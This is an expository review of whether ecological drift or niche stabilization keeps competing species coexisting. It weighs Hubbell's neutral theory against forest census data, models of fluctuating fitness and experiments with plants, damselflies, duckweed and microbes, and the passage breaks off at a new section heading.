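In 1997, Zhang and Lin let either fecundity or mortality vary among species in Hubbell's model, but not both, so no trade-off could compensate for the differences. Ecologists cite their work as evidence that small competitive asymmetries are enough to end the long coexistence that drift allows.

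Hubbell replied that limited dispersal slows exclusion enough for immigration and new species to replace the losses. Lake, Hubbell and Borda de Agua (2008) trace the idea to Hurtt and Pacala, who suggested in 1995 that limits on dispersal and on the arrival of seedlings could severely delay exclusion.

In Purves and Turnbull's main simulations, the number of seeds that reach a site always equals its expected value, but they report that the results also hold when seeds arrive at random, even in low numbers. Each species in their model competes for every site according to its share of all the community's seeds. If seeds fell mostly near their parents, exclusion would be even slower, but their simulations do not measure by how much.

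They also challenged the view that ecologists should prefer neutral theory because it is simpler. A neutral model has fewer parameters, but it requires all the traits that affect fitness to be correlated in exactly the right way. Of all the possible formulas linking lifespan to seed output, only one gives equal fitness, so they considered neutrality improbable even before looking at data.

That last step is weaker than the rest of the argument. Counting formulas gives a probability only if all of them are equally likely to occur in nature, and evolution does not produce trade-offs at random. If natural selection tends to make competitors equal, we would expect a trade-off close to the line of equal fitness.

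### Can natural selection produce equality?

Hubbell argued in 2005 and 2006 that visibly different species can be equal competitors, and that this should happen often in communities with many species. In a forest of several hundred species, two trees of the same species rarely have the same mix of neighboring species. A trait that helps against one competitor is of little use, because most of the tree's descendants will face different ones. *Leaf functional trait variation in New World tree communities* (Lake and Hubbell 2007) describes the expected result as a shared generalist strategy with broadly overlapping niches, and contrasts it with the classical idea that tropical species coexist because each is more specialized.

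Hubbell also questioned which differences between species matter. In the forest he studied on Barro Colorado Island, growth rates within a single tree species spanned nearly the whole range found in the community. If individuals of one species vary that much, the average difference between species may have little effect on which tree wins a site. He also knew of very few cases where anyone could attribute a plant species' disappearance from a community to competitive exclusion. The rarity of such cases is weak evidence, because exclusion among long-lived, nearly equal trees would take longer than anyone has studied a forest.

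Variation within species does not make different species equal competitors. If trees of one species survive 1 percent better on average, the species keeps that advantage over many deaths, however much its individual trees vary. The variation makes the advantage harder to detect in a small sample and can weaken selection on any one trait.

The larger problem is that selection for a shared strategy makes species more alike. It can explain why hundreds of similar shade-tolerant trees are nearly equal competitors, but not why a tree that lives 30 years should be exactly as fit as one that lives 300. If one strategy were best, selection should also have reduced the wide variation in traits that forests still contain.

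In simulations where species compete for a few distinct foods and there are more species than foods, selection makes some species converge on the same diet and others diverge, while some go extinct. Niche differences then determine how many diets there are, and how equal the competitors are affects how many species share each diet.

Leibold and colleagues (2019) modeled another way for species to evolve toward equality. In their model of many connected patches, the first species to reach an empty patch can adapt quickly enough to keep out later arrivals, even ones that were initially better suited to it. Over many colonizations, the species come to use the same range of habitats across the region. They then coexist neutrally at the regional scale, although one well-adapted species occupies each patch. A survey of the whole region could therefore fit neutral theory even if one could predict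 each patch's species from its history.

### Groups of near-equal species

In *Self-organized similarity, the evolutionary emergence of groups of similar species* (2006), Scheffer and van Nes proposed that competitors can survive together if they are either sufficiently different or sufficiently similar. In their Lotka-Volterra model, species evolved into regularly spaced groups of similar species. MacArthur and the biologist Richard Levins had predicted in 1967 that competitors could converge. According to *The Evolution of Functionally Redundant Species; Evidence from Beetles*, ecologists at the time thought that only one species would eventually remain in each niche.

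A small calculation shows where the groups come from. Consider seed-eating species with the bell-curve diets described earlier, all of width 1, and suppose that they are equally fit. Two species that prefer sizes 0 and 2.5 have an overlap of 0.21 and coexist. A third species that is rare and prefers a size between them grows at

$$r\left(1 - \frac{\rho_{13} + \rho_{23}}{1 + \rho_{12}}\right)$$

where each $\rho$ is the overlap between two species. The table gives the result for different preferences. Time is in units of $1/r$, the time in which a population with plenty of room grows about 2.7-fold. The last column gives the extra self-limitation, as a share of the normal amount, that every species would need for the third to recover from rarity.

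| Distance from the nearer resident | Decline per unit of time | Time to shrink to a thousandth | Extra self-limitation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 3,200 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 340 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 86 | 9.8% |
| 1.25 (midway) | 11.9% | 58 | 14.4% |

The species midway between the residents competes strongly with both and disappears first. A species very close to one resident competes almost fully with it but little with the other, so it lasts more than 50 times as long. Science Trends' *Trait-Based Clustering As An Indicator Of Species Competition* describes the same process with many species, where a well-spaced set gains an early lead and the others disappear, those farthest from a leader first. For a long time, the survivors form a cluster around each leader.

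These clusters are temporary. With only the competition in the table, each one eventually thins to a single species, its leader. In the smooth equations, these leaders coexist permanently because their diets are spaced far enough apart.

The groups become permanent if each species also limits itself in a way that similar species do not share. Scheffer and van Nes included a term for this in their model, which could represent a parasite that attacks a species once it becomes common. With an extra self-limitation of 5 percent, the third species in the table recovers if its preference is within about 0.2 of a resident's but still disappears if it is midway between the two residents, which leaves a lasting group with a gap beside it.

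The 2013 article *Emergent neutrality or hidden niches* objected that such a model does not show neutrality. If every species has its own limit, species that look the same on the modeled axis differ somewhere else, and that hidden difference lets them coexist. The objection is correct about the permanent groups. Similarity still helps, because the species closest to a resident needs only 0.3 percent extra self-limitation, compared with 14.4 percent for the one in the middle. Without the extra self-limitation, similarity only delays exclusion.

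Other kinds of stabilization may also maintain groups. *Lumpy species coexistence arises robustly in fluctuating resource environments* (Sakavara et al., 2017) uses an established model of competition for two resources. When the supply of both fluctuates, as it does with seasons and tides, species in the model survive in clumps along a trait axis.

Rodríguez-Sánchez, van Nes and Scheffer (2020), in *Neutral competition boosts cycles and chaos in simulated food webs*, modelled food webs in which predators prefer different prey. They varied the strength of competition between prey species relative to competition within them, and simulated 200 food webs at each of 25 relative strengths. Abundances were most likely to fluctuate chaotically when the two kinds of competition were, on average, equally strong. The number of surviving prey species also peaked at about that point.

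Near-equality explains only part of this diversity. Chaos required predators with different prey preferences, and a constant trickle of immigrants kept any prey species from disappearing permanently. Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues cannot tell whether chaos increases diversity or diversity makes chaos more likely.

The best-known field evidence for groups of similar species comes from predatory beetles. Scheffer and colleagues found in 2015 that beetle species that live together are either very similar in size or differ by at least 35 percent, and that differences of 10 to 20 percent are rare. The same few body sizes recur around the world. Because size strongly affects what these beetles can eat, the pattern fits the theory of self-organized groups. The pattern is not enough to show whether beetles of the same size are equal competitors, because they may differ in an unmeasured way, such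 as when they hunt. A survey of body sizes also cannot show whether a group is permanent or slowly thinning out.

### Drift inside a regulated community

Species that coexist stably are also equal in one limited sense, because at equilibrium they all have a growth rate of zero, however different their traits. *Ecological Equivalence* (Doncaster 2009) illustrates this with a strong competitor that takes space from a fast-growing fugitive species and is unaffected by it. If the strong species could reach 600 individuals alone and the fugitive 1,000, they settle at 600 and 400. If the strong species' limit rises to 700, the fugitive falls to 300 and the total remains 1,000. An observer would see a full community in which one species' gain is the other's loss, as in Hubbell's theory.

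The difference appears after a disturbance. If a disease cuts the fugitive's population from 400 to 200, the species recovers, whereas a neutral species would have no tendency to do so. Doncaster also simulated communities of identical species and communities of very different ones, and both had similarly shaped distributions of common and rare species. But the communities of different species contained more than twice as many individuals, because species with different niches crowd each other less.

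Purves and Turnbull think most real communities regulate their mix of traits, although individual species may still drift. A tropical forest might have a typical mix of fast-growing pioneers with light wood and slow-growing trees with dense wood. If a storm opens large gaps, pioneers increase for a while and then decline as the canopy closes. Chance may still determine which pioneer species becomes more common.

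Niche models of this trade-off usually let only a few strategies coexist, whereas real tropical forests have many species clustered at the slow-growing, shade-tolerant end. Drift within groups could explain the difference. *Trade-off shapes diversity in eco-evolutionary dynamics* describes a model in which such groups evolve without being built in. Competing strains separated into functional niches because rare strategies had an advantage, while abundances within each niche changed mostly by drift. Sometimes drift pushed strains within a niche far enough apart for selection to split them into two groups.

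Field data support the regulation of traits more clearly than they support drift. Mongabay's *Rainforest biodiversity results from habitat specialization rather than chance* (2008) reports a study of more than 1,100 tree species in a 25-hectare plot in Ecuador's Yasuní forest. Nathan Kraft and colleagues measured the species' traits and compared neighboring trees with what chance would produce. Neighbors were often less alike than a neutral model predicts, but some traits were more alike than expected, which suggests that local conditions exclude unsuitable species. Neither finding rules out drift among species with very similar traits.

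Regulation also changes how fast drift removes species. Suppose that pioneers always hold 200 places in a plot of 1,000 trees, and that another pioneer replaces each one that dies. Two equally fit pioneer species starting with 100 trees each would coexist for about 140 generations on average, compared with about 690 if they shared the whole plot. The pioneer group persists, but its species disappear sooner because drift acts on a smaller population. Small groups therefore depend more on immigrants and new species to remain diverse.

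## Do forests change at the speed that drift predicts?

Forests change much faster than drift predicts. In the Panamanian forest where Hubbell worked, the most common species lost a quarter of its trees in about half a generation, while drift would typically have changed its numbers by less than 1 percent. The earliest tests of neutral theory could not detect this, because they compared the theory with a single count of each species.

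### What abundance curves could not settle

Hubbell tested his theory by fitting its predicted mix of common and rare species to real communities. *A niche remedy for the dynamical problems of neutral theory* (Noble and Fagan, 2015) reports that he adjusted only the rates of speciation and migration and found good fits for several forests, a plankton community and the bats of Barro Colorado Island. The fit was worse along the Manu River in Peru, where the seven most common tree species were more abundant than predicted. He could correct this by giving species slightly different chances of survival, which was an early hint that the assumption of exact equality was too strict.

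In 2003 the ecologist Brian McGill compared the neutral curve with the lognormal and concluded that the neutral curve fitted no better. The lognormal is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of abundance, and it does not require species to be equal. Later that year Igor Volkov and colleagues worked out an exact formula for the neutral curve and reported that the curve fitted the Barro Colorado trees better than the lognormal did, with fewer adjustable parameters.

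According to Noble and Fagan, this debate led ecologists to recognize that niche models and neutral models can generate similar abundance curves. This happens because an abundance curve records how many species have each abundance, but not which species they are. If one species falls from 400 trees to 100 while another rises from 100 to 400, the curve stays the same.

Kalyuzhny, Kadmon and Shnerb (2014), in *A generalized neutral theory explains static and dynamic properties of biotic communities*, fitted two models to the 1995 Barro Colorado census. One included drift alone, and the other also let the fitness of whole species rise and fall. Each explained about 93 percent of the variation in the abundance curve, although the two predict very different rates of change.

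### Counting the same forest again

Field teams have censused the 50-hectare Barro Colorado plot about every five years since the early 1980s, mapping, measuring and identifying every free-standing woody stem at least 1 centimeter thick. The eight censuses up to 2015 cover roughly 300 species.

Under drift, each tree dies or reproduces independently, so most gains and losses cancel. A species with $N$ trees typically changes by about $\sqrt{N}$ in a generation. *The effect of environmental stochasticity on species richness in neutral communities* (2016) applies this rule to the plot's most common species, which fell from 40,000 stems to 30,000 in about half a generation. The rule gives a change of about 200 stems in a whole generation. Random changes accumulate with the square root of time, so drift alone would need roughly 2,500 generations to change the species' abundance by 10,000 stems.

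Less common species also change in abundance faster than drift predicts. Quanta Magazine's *A Timely Fix for a Grand Theory of Nature* reports that a small tree, *Inga marginata*, had 400 individuals in the plot in 2005 and nearly twice as many by 2010. Drift would typically change a population of that size by about 20 individuals in a generation. The ecologist Ryan Chisholm examined more than 4,000 tree species in 12 forests around the world, and in all 12 the changes were much larger than neutral theory predicts.

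Striking cases like *Inga marginata* could be exceptions, but Kalyuzhny and colleagues tested the plot's species together. They compared the distribution of changes in abundance between 1985 and 2005 with simulations of drift, and the two differed significantly (P < 0.0001). They also divided each species' change by the square root of its starting number. If drift were the only cause, the results would vary equally for rare and common species, but they varied much more for common ones.

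Measures that summarize the whole community distinguish drift from niche dynamics less well. *Tropical Forests Are Non-Equilibrium Ecosystems Governed by Interspecific Competition* presents a niche model in which the similarity between successive censuses declines just as neutral theory predicts, both at Barro Colorado and at Pasoh in Malaysia. *Measuring change in biological communities* reports that the composition of the Barro Colorado plot changed less than expected and describes this as consistent with neutral dynamics. But the expectation came from shuffling trees among the censuses, not from a model of drift. Most trees survive from one census to the next, so almost any forest would change less than a shuffled one.

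### How old would a common species have to be?

Drift is also too slow to produce very abundant species in a realistic time, which ecologists call the species-age problem. In Hubbell's theory, the few new species that become common gain only about two individuals per generation on average, however abundant they already are. A species would need about 50 million generations to reach 100 million trees. If a generation lasts 50 years, that is 2.5 billion years, more than half the age of the Earth.

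Drift also removes common species too slowly. Kalyuzhny and colleagues cite predicted extinction times of up to billions of years. Proportional growth avoids this problem because a species that grew by 1 percent per generation would go from one tree to 100 million in about 1,850 generations.

Protracted speciation addresses the opposite problem, that rare species die out too soon, and does not make common species younger. Noble and Fagan think the species-age problem may have no solution if all species are equal.

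Their own remedy is to add stabilization by letting each species' reproduction fall as competition increases, especially competition from its own kind. In their model, this corrects both errors by lengthening the average lifetime of species and removing the extremely long lifetimes. The censuses are not necessarily evidence of stabilization, however, because a changing environment can also make common species rise and fall faster.

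### Good and bad years for a whole species

A drought or an insect outbreak affects many trees of a species in the same way, so their losses add up instead of canceling, and the population changes in proportion to its size. The table compares typical drift over one generation with a bad spell that kills an extra 10 percent of a species' trees.

| Trees of the species | Typical change from drift | Loss in the bad spell |
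|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 250 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 4,000 |

Drift matters at least as much as the environment for the rarest species but is almost irrelevant for the most common ones. Real changes in abundance usually follow the proportional pattern, according to *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes*.

Kalyuzhny and colleagues built this into Hubbell's model as what later papers call the time-averaged neutral theory. When a tree dies and no immigrant replaces it, species $k$ fills the gap with probability

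$$P(k) = \frac{N_k f_k}{\sum_i N_i f_i}$$

where $N_k$ is its number of trees and $f_k$ is its current fitness. At fixed intervals each species draws a new fitness at random from the same distribution, whose average is 1, so the species are equal in the long run. If fitness never varies, the model reduces to Hubbell's.

With these fluctuations, the model's predictions were compatible with the changes at Barro Colorado over 20 years (P = 0.09) and over 5 years (P = 0.18), though a P-value of 0.09 shows only that the data do not clearly contradict the model. The same parameter values also matched the gradual change in the forest's composition much better than drift did. Some improvement was inevitable because the model has two more parameters than Hubbell's, the size of the fluctuations and how long they last. The improvement for the 5-year changes remains after a standard statistical penalty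 for the extra parameters.

Chisholm and colleagues reached a similar result with a different model. According to Quanta Magazine, they simulated a forest in Panama and one in Malaysia using nearly 30 years of census data. In one version of the model, trees of the same species shared good and bad years, and in the other they did not. Both versions reproduced the number of species and the mix of common and rare ones, but only the first came close to matching the changes in each species' numbers.

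### Equality on average buys less time

Environmental fluctuations make populations swing more widely, so species approach extinction sooner. Danino, Kessler and Shnerb (2016), in *Stability of two-species communities*, calculated how long two species persist together when their fitnesses fluctuate but are equal on average. In large communities, this time grows with the square of the logarithm of community size, whereas under drift it grows in proportion to size.

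Suppose fitness randomly favors one species or the other by about 20 percent, and the advantage changes about once a generation. The next table gives the average number of generations until one species disappears when the two start with equal shares, alongside the earlier results for drift and for a steady advantage.

| Community size | Drift alone | Equal on average, with fluctuations | Steady 1 percent advantage |
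|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 690 | 290 | 320 |
| 1,000,000 | 690,000 | 2,500 | 980 |

In the larger community, environmental fluctuations remove more than 99 percent of the coexistence time that equality between species would add in a constant environment. An equalizing mechanism that made two species exactly equal on average would extend their coexistence from 980 generations to a few thousand, not to hundreds of thousands.

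These figures assume that fluctuations do not favor rare species. In some conditions fluctuations do favor them, through what Chesson called the storage effect. Danino and colleagues illustrate it with a community of eight red individuals and two green ones, in which the currently favored species fills every gap left by a death. Each species is favored half the time, and the individual that dies is red 80 percent of the time, so green gains a place with probability 0.4 and loses one with probability 0.1. The rare species therefore tends to increase, even though red and green are equal on average.

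The storage effect depends on how individuals compete. If pairs of individuals meet at random and the favored one replaces the other, the green species gains and loses places equally often. Kalyuzhny and colleagues likewise attribute the storage effect in their model to the assumption that the environment affects which species fills a gap but not which trees die.

With the storage effect, coexistence time in a large community grows as $N^{1/\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the number of generations that a good or bad spell lasts. If spells last half a generation, doubling the community quadruples the time. If they last two generations, doubling the community multiplies the time by only 1.4, a weaker gain than under drift. The storage effect can also offset a steady advantage smaller than about half the square of the fluctuations, so fluctuations of 20 percent could offset an advantage of up to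 about 2 percent.

A time-averaged model with a storage effect therefore contains a stabilizing mechanism and is not neutral in Hubbell's sense. Kalyuzhny and colleagues accept this and describe their theory as both neutral and niche-based. In simulations of 1,000 trees and ten species, the storage effect pulled each species toward about 100 trees. It also made extinction times for common species level off instead of growing with abundance, which removes the species-age problem. Whether it helped rare species depended on the parameters. When one species had a 10 percent advantage and fluctuations were weak, that species still took over.

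These fluctuations seem to do little to help species coexist in real forests. Fung, Chisholm and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal population variability in local forest communities has mixed effects*, fitted Danino and colleagues' model to 21 forest plots with about 3 million trees in total and censuses spanning 6 to 31 years. The net effect on coexistence was usually negative, because the added risk of extinction outweighed any advantage that fluctuations gave to rare species, but it was sometimes positive or negligible.

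### Stabilization among neighboring trees

If fluctuations usually shorten coexistence, something else must help species last. One candidate is the harm that trees do to neighbors of their own species, for example by attracting pests and diseases that attack both. Hülsmann, Chisholm and colleagues, including Hubbell, measured this harm in 23 forest plots on several continents for *Latitudinal patterns in stabilizing density dependence of forest communities* (2024).

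Researchers followed saplings from one census to the next and tested whether, at the same total crowding, those with more neighbors of their own species were more likely to die. If species were interchangeable, the neighbors' identity would make no difference. Averaged across species, saplings with more neighbors of their own species were more likely to die at 22 of the 23 sites, which is a stabilizing effect.

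The effect was modest. Increasing the density of same-species neighbors from the first to the third quartile raised a sapling's yearly risk of death by an average of 6.6 percent (confidence interval 2.8 to 10.6 percent). A yearly risk of 2 percent, for example, would become about 2.13 percent. The average effect was not significantly stronger in the tropics, contrary to a long-standing hypothesis about why tropical forests are so diverse.

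In tropical forests, though, the effect was stronger for rare species. One more neighbor of the same species, 2 centimeters thick and a meter away, raised the risk of death by 0.76 percent for species with one tree per hectare and by 0.30 percent for species with 100. Strong self-limitation may keep these species rare, but Hülsmann and colleagues caution that rarity could instead be the cause of the stronger effect. Pathogens of a common species may already be everywhere, so one more neighbor makes little difference.

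These results contradict strict neutrality, but they do not establish that the forests are stable. The strength of the effect varied greatly among species. In simulations, variation above a certain level tends to reduce diversity, because species that suffer more from their own kind are at a disadvantage. The variation exceeded that level at 19 of the 22 sites, but not at Barro Colorado. Hülsmann and colleagues note that their estimates do not match the simulated quantities exactly. They also studied only sapling survival, while a species' growth when rare depends on its whole life cycle.

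The effect of neighbors may also change over time. Wang, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Long-term dynamics of density dependence*, followed adult trees at Barro Colorado through seven intervals between 1981 and 2015. Crowding by other species consistently slowed growth, but its effect on survival varied between intervals. A measurement from a single interval could therefore give a wrong estimate of how strongly species limit themselves relative to others.

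### What the censuses leave of neutral theory

Neutral theory still describes some features of a forest at a given moment, particularly at larger scales. In *Resolving non-neutrality across scales in a hyperdiverse tropical forest*, Zgaga, Villegas and colleagues (2026) divided the Barro Colorado plot into square cells and measured which of the 100 most common species tended to occur in the same cells. They discarded associations that random sampling could produce, counted the independent patterns that remained, and compared the counts with those from 100 simulated neutral forests.

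The real and simulated forests differed clearly in small cells but matched once the cells were about 25 to 30 meters wide. Similarly, from 25 to 500 meters, the chance that two trees belong to the same species declined with distance as neutral models predict, but trees 5 meters apart belonged to the same species 15 to 21 percent more often than that trend implies.

Even above 30 meters the match is partial, because the two or three strongest patterns of association remained stronger in the forest than in the simulations. At 25 meters, two trees belonged to the same species 6.2 percent of the time in the forest but 2.4 percent in the neutral model, which does not reproduce the dominance of the two most common species. May, Huth and Wiegand (2015) had found in *Moving beyond abundance distributions* that a neutral model could match each of six patterns in the plot separately, but Zgaga and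 colleagues note that such models do not match all six at once. Zgaga and colleagues treat the eight censuses as separate snapshots, so their analysis does not test the speed of change.

There is also some evidence that arrivals balance losses. Condit, Chisholm and Hubbell (2012), in *Thirty Years of Forest Census at Barro Colorado*, counted the species that appeared in each census after being absent from the one before. They concluded that enough new species arrive to maintain the plot's 291 species even if all species are equal. Immigration could therefore replace the species that drift removes from the plot, but it would also replace species that lose to better competitors.

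Hubbell told Quanta Magazine that environmental variation was necessary for the theory to work over time, at least for some species, and that it seemed to matter more for common species than rare ones. He also pointed out that the new models do not identify what causes the fluctuations. Fung's team planned to look at temperature and rainfall, and he expected the work to take two decades.

It is much harder to test whether species are equal on average than whether they drift. If fitness swings randomly by 20 percent each generation and one species has a steady advantage of 1 percent, it takes about 400 generations for the advantage to change abundance as much as the accumulated random swings typically do. The Barro Colorado censuses cover less than one generation.

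## What happens in experiments when stabilization or equality is changed?

When researchers take away the advantage of being rare, plant communities lose diversity within two generations. When two species compete for the same resources, the weaker one lasts longer if they are nearly equal, but it still disappears. The evidence for the second result comes mainly from one 11-year experiment with prairie plants. Unlike forest censuses, these experiments let researchers choose which species compete, how common each one is and sometimes how strongly the species limit one another.

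### Ten annual plants without an advantage when rare

Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009), in *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, studied ten species of annual plants. The plants grow on rocky outcrops in northern Santa Barbara County, California, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Scientists Demonstrate Importance of Niche Differences in Biodiversity*. The species differ in ways that could reduce competition. Their roots reach depths of 50 to 169 centimeters, and in 2007 the earliest species had shed half their seeds by mid-April and the latest by late August.

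Levine and HilleRisLambers could not remove niche differences from living plants, so they removed the effect of those differences on each species' numbers. Every community began with 15 grams of seed per square meter, divided evenly among ten species. In ten control plots, they harvested all the seeds, estimated how many buried seeds would survive until the next year, and sowed the resulting mix into a new plot at the same total weight. In ten other plots, they measured how well each species survived and reproduced, calculated how fast its population would have grown if it limited its competitors as strongly as itself, and sowed the next year's mix in the resulting proportions.

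The calculated growth rates differed among species by several orders of magnitude. After two generations, Shannon diversity, which rises with both the number of species and how evenly individuals are divided among them, was 0.67 units higher in the control plots than in the other plots, a difference of more than 50 percent. If the measure uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this gap is equivalent to almost doubling the number of equally common species.

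Levine and HilleRisLambers also projected that, without niche differences, one species, *Salvia columbariae*, would make up 99.9 percent of the community after 15 years. A different calculation, which used each species' average performance over two years, gave 29 years. The timing is uncertain, but both estimates are far shorter than expected if the species were nearly equal competitors.

To check whether drift could explain the loss of diversity, the researchers simulated 100,000 neutral communities with the same number of plants and the same variation in seed production between individuals. Fewer than one in 10,000 lost as much diversity as the plots in either group. So even the control plots changed faster than drift predicts, probably because the equal starting mix was far from the species' usual abundances.

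The low diversity in the plots without niche differences follows partly from the design. The researchers set the seed mix using a model fitted to the plants, so these plots show what the measured fitness differences imply if the model is right. The model did describe the fall in seed production with crowding better than seven alternatives. In a separate experiment that depended less on the model, Levine and HilleRisLambers varied how common each species was and found that its growth rate increased as it became rarer. Two generations are too few to show that all ten species would persist.

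Ellner, Adler and Levine (2010), in *Coexistence of perennial plants*, applied the same idea to longer-lived plants, but only in a model fitted to data from a sagebrush steppe. In the model, every species had a positive growth rate as long as the stabilizing mechanisms operated.

### Prairie plants that were almost equal

Levine and HilleRisLambers changed stabilization but not fitness differences. In *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes of plant competition for nutrients* (2007), Dybzinski and Tilman examined how the size of a competitive difference affects the speed of exclusion. They grew six prairie perennials in competition for 11 years. They also grew each species alone to measure the lowest levels of soil nitrate ($R^*$) and light ($I^*$) at which it could persist. By Tilman's rule for a single shared resource, the species with the lower requirement should win.

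In six of the eight species pairs tested, one species had both the lower nitrate requirement ($R^*$) and the lower light requirement ($I^*$), and it excluded the other. Exclusion was slower when the two species' requirements were more similar. Differences in nitrate requirements mattered more on poor soils, while differences in light requirements mattered more on nitrogen-rich soils, where less light reached the ground.

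This is the most direct experimental evidence that near-equality delays exclusion. However, the experiment compared different pairs of species without changing any species' competitive ability, so pairs with similar resource requirements might also have been alike in other ways. Dybzinski and Tilman ruled out two other explanations, differences in the species' starting abundances and neutral drift. A coincidence is also less likely because the speed of exclusion depended most on how much the species differed in their requirement for whichever resource was scarce in the soil.

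The soil result suggests a way to equalize two competitors without changing either one. Suppose that one species needs much less nitrate than another, but only slightly less light. Adding nitrogen should slow the exclusion of the weaker species, because the large difference in nitrate requirements would matter less. But the stronger species would still win, because it needs less of both resources.

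In the other two pairs, one species needed less nitrate, the other needed less light, and both persisted. As with plants limited by nitrogen and phosphorus, this trade-off can stabilize coexistence if each species mainly uses up the resource that limits it. Dybzinski and Tilman were not sure that competition for resources alone explained the coexistence. They also could not rule out that one species was slowly being excluded, because 11 years may cover only a few generations of a long-lived plant.

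Few of the species pairs coexisted, and the researchers suggested that other mechanisms help maintain the diversity of natural prairies. The experiment used uniform soil, dense sowing and regular watering, with little disturbance and few herbivores. These conditions make species easier to compare, but they also remove much of the environmental variation that could give a rare species an advantage.

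### Damselflies that gained nothing from being rare

Neutral theory predicts that how well a species does depends on how crowded the community is, regardless of which species are crowding it. Siepielski, Hung and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Experimental evidence for neutral community dynamics governing an insect assemblage*, using two distantly related species of *Enallagma*, a genus of damselflies whose young live in lakes and hunt small prey.

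In an experiment with two damselfly species, changing their proportions while keeping the total number of damselflies constant did not make either species do better when it was relatively rare. When the total number was increased instead, individuals of both species died at much higher rates and grew much more slowly. In the same study's survey of 20 natural lakes, the species' growth rates, death rates and relative abundances did not vary with the main environmental differences.

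*Enallagma* damselflies do differ in niche from their sister genus, *Ischnura*, and earlier experiments had found strong coexistence mechanisms between the two. In a conference abstract with the same title as the later paper, Siepielski, Hung and colleagues (2009) proposed that such mechanisms keep each genus in the lake and limit its total numbers, while drift determines how common each species is within the genus. Purves and Turnbull expected much the same of groups such as pioneer trees in forests.

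Even a very small advantage when rare would keep such similar species together. If two species are equally fit and their niche overlap is 0.99, a rare one grows faster than a common one by only about 1 percent of its maximum growth rate. In a community of a million, that advantage is enough for them to coexist almost indefinitely. The experiment can therefore rule out strong stabilization, but it would have to detect effects of about 1 percent to distinguish drift from weak stabilization.

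In *A framework for linking competitor ecological differences to coexistence* (2019), Ousterhout, Serrano and colleagues, including Siepielski, got more mixed results when they varied the proportions of three *Enallagma* species in five lakes with different conditions. In some communities, members of a species slowed each other's growth or raised each other's death rate more than other species did. In many others, the harm within and between species was equal, or other species had the larger effect. The effects were generally weak, and one species often affected another more than it was affected in return. The differences between species that the experiment could measure did not consistently help the rare one, and Ousterhout and colleagues concluded that they probably contribute little to maintaining the diversity of *Enallagma*.

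The review *Linking human impacts to community processes in terrestrial and freshwater ecosystems* describes the damselflies as perhaps the best-documented case of drift shaping a community. It lists only a few other studies that quantify drift, including Gilbert and Levine's 2017 work on plants, and calls drift the most understudied process that shapes communities.

### Drift against selection in duckweed

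Jewell and Bell (2022), in *A basic community dynamics experiment*, measured drift by starting many copies of the same community and tracking how far they diverged. They used four species of duckweed, tiny plants that float on ponds. Each of 48 outdoor tanks held 500 liters of water and started with 2,000 to 3,000 plants. There were 12 tanks for each of four starting mixes, in which a species could make up 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the community. The experiment ran for 12 weeks, or about a dozen generations, and they sampled every tank every two weeks.

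They divided the change in each species' share into three parts:

$$Y_{ij} - Y_{\text{initial}} = (Y_{ij} - Y_i) + (Y_i - Y) + (Y - Y_{\text{initial}})$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the species' final share in one tank, $Y_i$ is its average final share in tanks with the same starting mix, $Y$ is its average final share across all tanks, and $Y_{\text{initial}}$ is its average share at the start. The first term on the right is the difference among tanks that started alike, which they attribute to drift. The middle term is the lasting effect of the starting mix. The last term is the change common to all tanks, which they call sorting.

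Suppose a species' average share across all tanks rises from 25 to 45 percent. In tanks where it started at 10 percent, it ends at 43 percent on average, and in one of those tanks it ends at 41 percent. Its final share in that tank is 16 points above the initial average, which is the sum of 20 points from sorting, −2 from the starting mix and −2 from drift. Jewell and Bell square each part and add up the squares over all the tanks to see which part contributes most.

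Sorting became by far the strongest influence as the experiment went on, and the communities moved toward the same stable mix of species. A species that started far from its usual share changed mostly through sorting, while one that started close to it was more subject to drift.

A steady fitness advantage would also move every tank in the same direction, so sorting by itself is not evidence of stabilization. Jewell and Bell tested for stabilization by checking whether each species increased more when its share was small, and found that it did. Counting errors weaken that test, because each sample covered only about 5 percent of the water surface, and a species overcounted by chance in one sample would seem to decline in the next. But counting errors would not make tanks with different starting mixes converge, so the evidence for stabilization is fairly strong.

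The design also limited drift. In a community of 2,500 plants, drift would typically move a species from 25 percent by only about 4 percentage points in a dozen generations, and by less as the plants multiplied. Finding that sorting dominates under these conditions does not show that drift is unimportant in small or isolated ponds.

### Bacteria, small tanks and scarce seeds

The review *Experimental systems are essential for strengthening ecological modeling of microbiomes* argues that measuring drift requires controlled experiments, because drift is hard to distinguish from dispersal or weak selection in a single survey of a community. *Direct quantification of ecological drift at the population level* (Fodelianakis, Valenzuela-Cuevas and colleagues, 2020) isolated drift in simple bacterial communities and found that it increased the variability of the bacteria's growth rates by an average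 of 1.4 to 2 percent.

They then used these measurements to simulate more complex communities, in which drift had more influence when selection was strong and dispersal was low. Strong selection probably increases the influence of drift because it makes the losing populations small, and chance affects small populations most.

Several experiments have varied community size or immigration directly. *Ecosystem size-induced environmental fluctuations affect the temporal dynamics of community assembly mechanisms* compared communities in tanks of different sizes and found that the direct effect of drift was strongest in the small tanks. But the large tanks seemed to show more random change over time, which the researchers suggest could reflect growing populations or samples that missed part of the community. Such estimates of drift depend more on the statistical method than the results from Jewell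 and Bell's replicated starting mixes do.

*Stochastic Forces in Microbial Community Assembly* reports an experiment in which microbial communities started from different numbers of founders. By the eighth day, a single species dominated some of the communities that started from very diluted samples. The researchers caution that eight days may be too short to identify the final state, since other species could recover. They also note that small wells favor both drift and the dominance of the strongest species.

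An experiment with prairie plants comes closer to changing competitors' advantages. In *Regional Processes Mediate Ecological Selection and the Distribution of Plant Diversity*, researchers varied the number of seeds that arrived and the number of species among them. When fewer seeds of big bluestem, a dominant tall grass, reached a plot, it established less successfully and spread more slowly. This let weaker competitors establish and increase their cover, and the resulting differences between plots lasted through the first five years.

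This result fits Hurtt and Pacala's proposal that a shortage of seeds delays exclusion. Big bluestem's slower spread gave the weaker species more time, but the experiment did not show whether big bluestem would eventually take over, or whether the weaker species would recover if they became rare and big bluestem became common.

### Niche and fitness differences in 953 pairs

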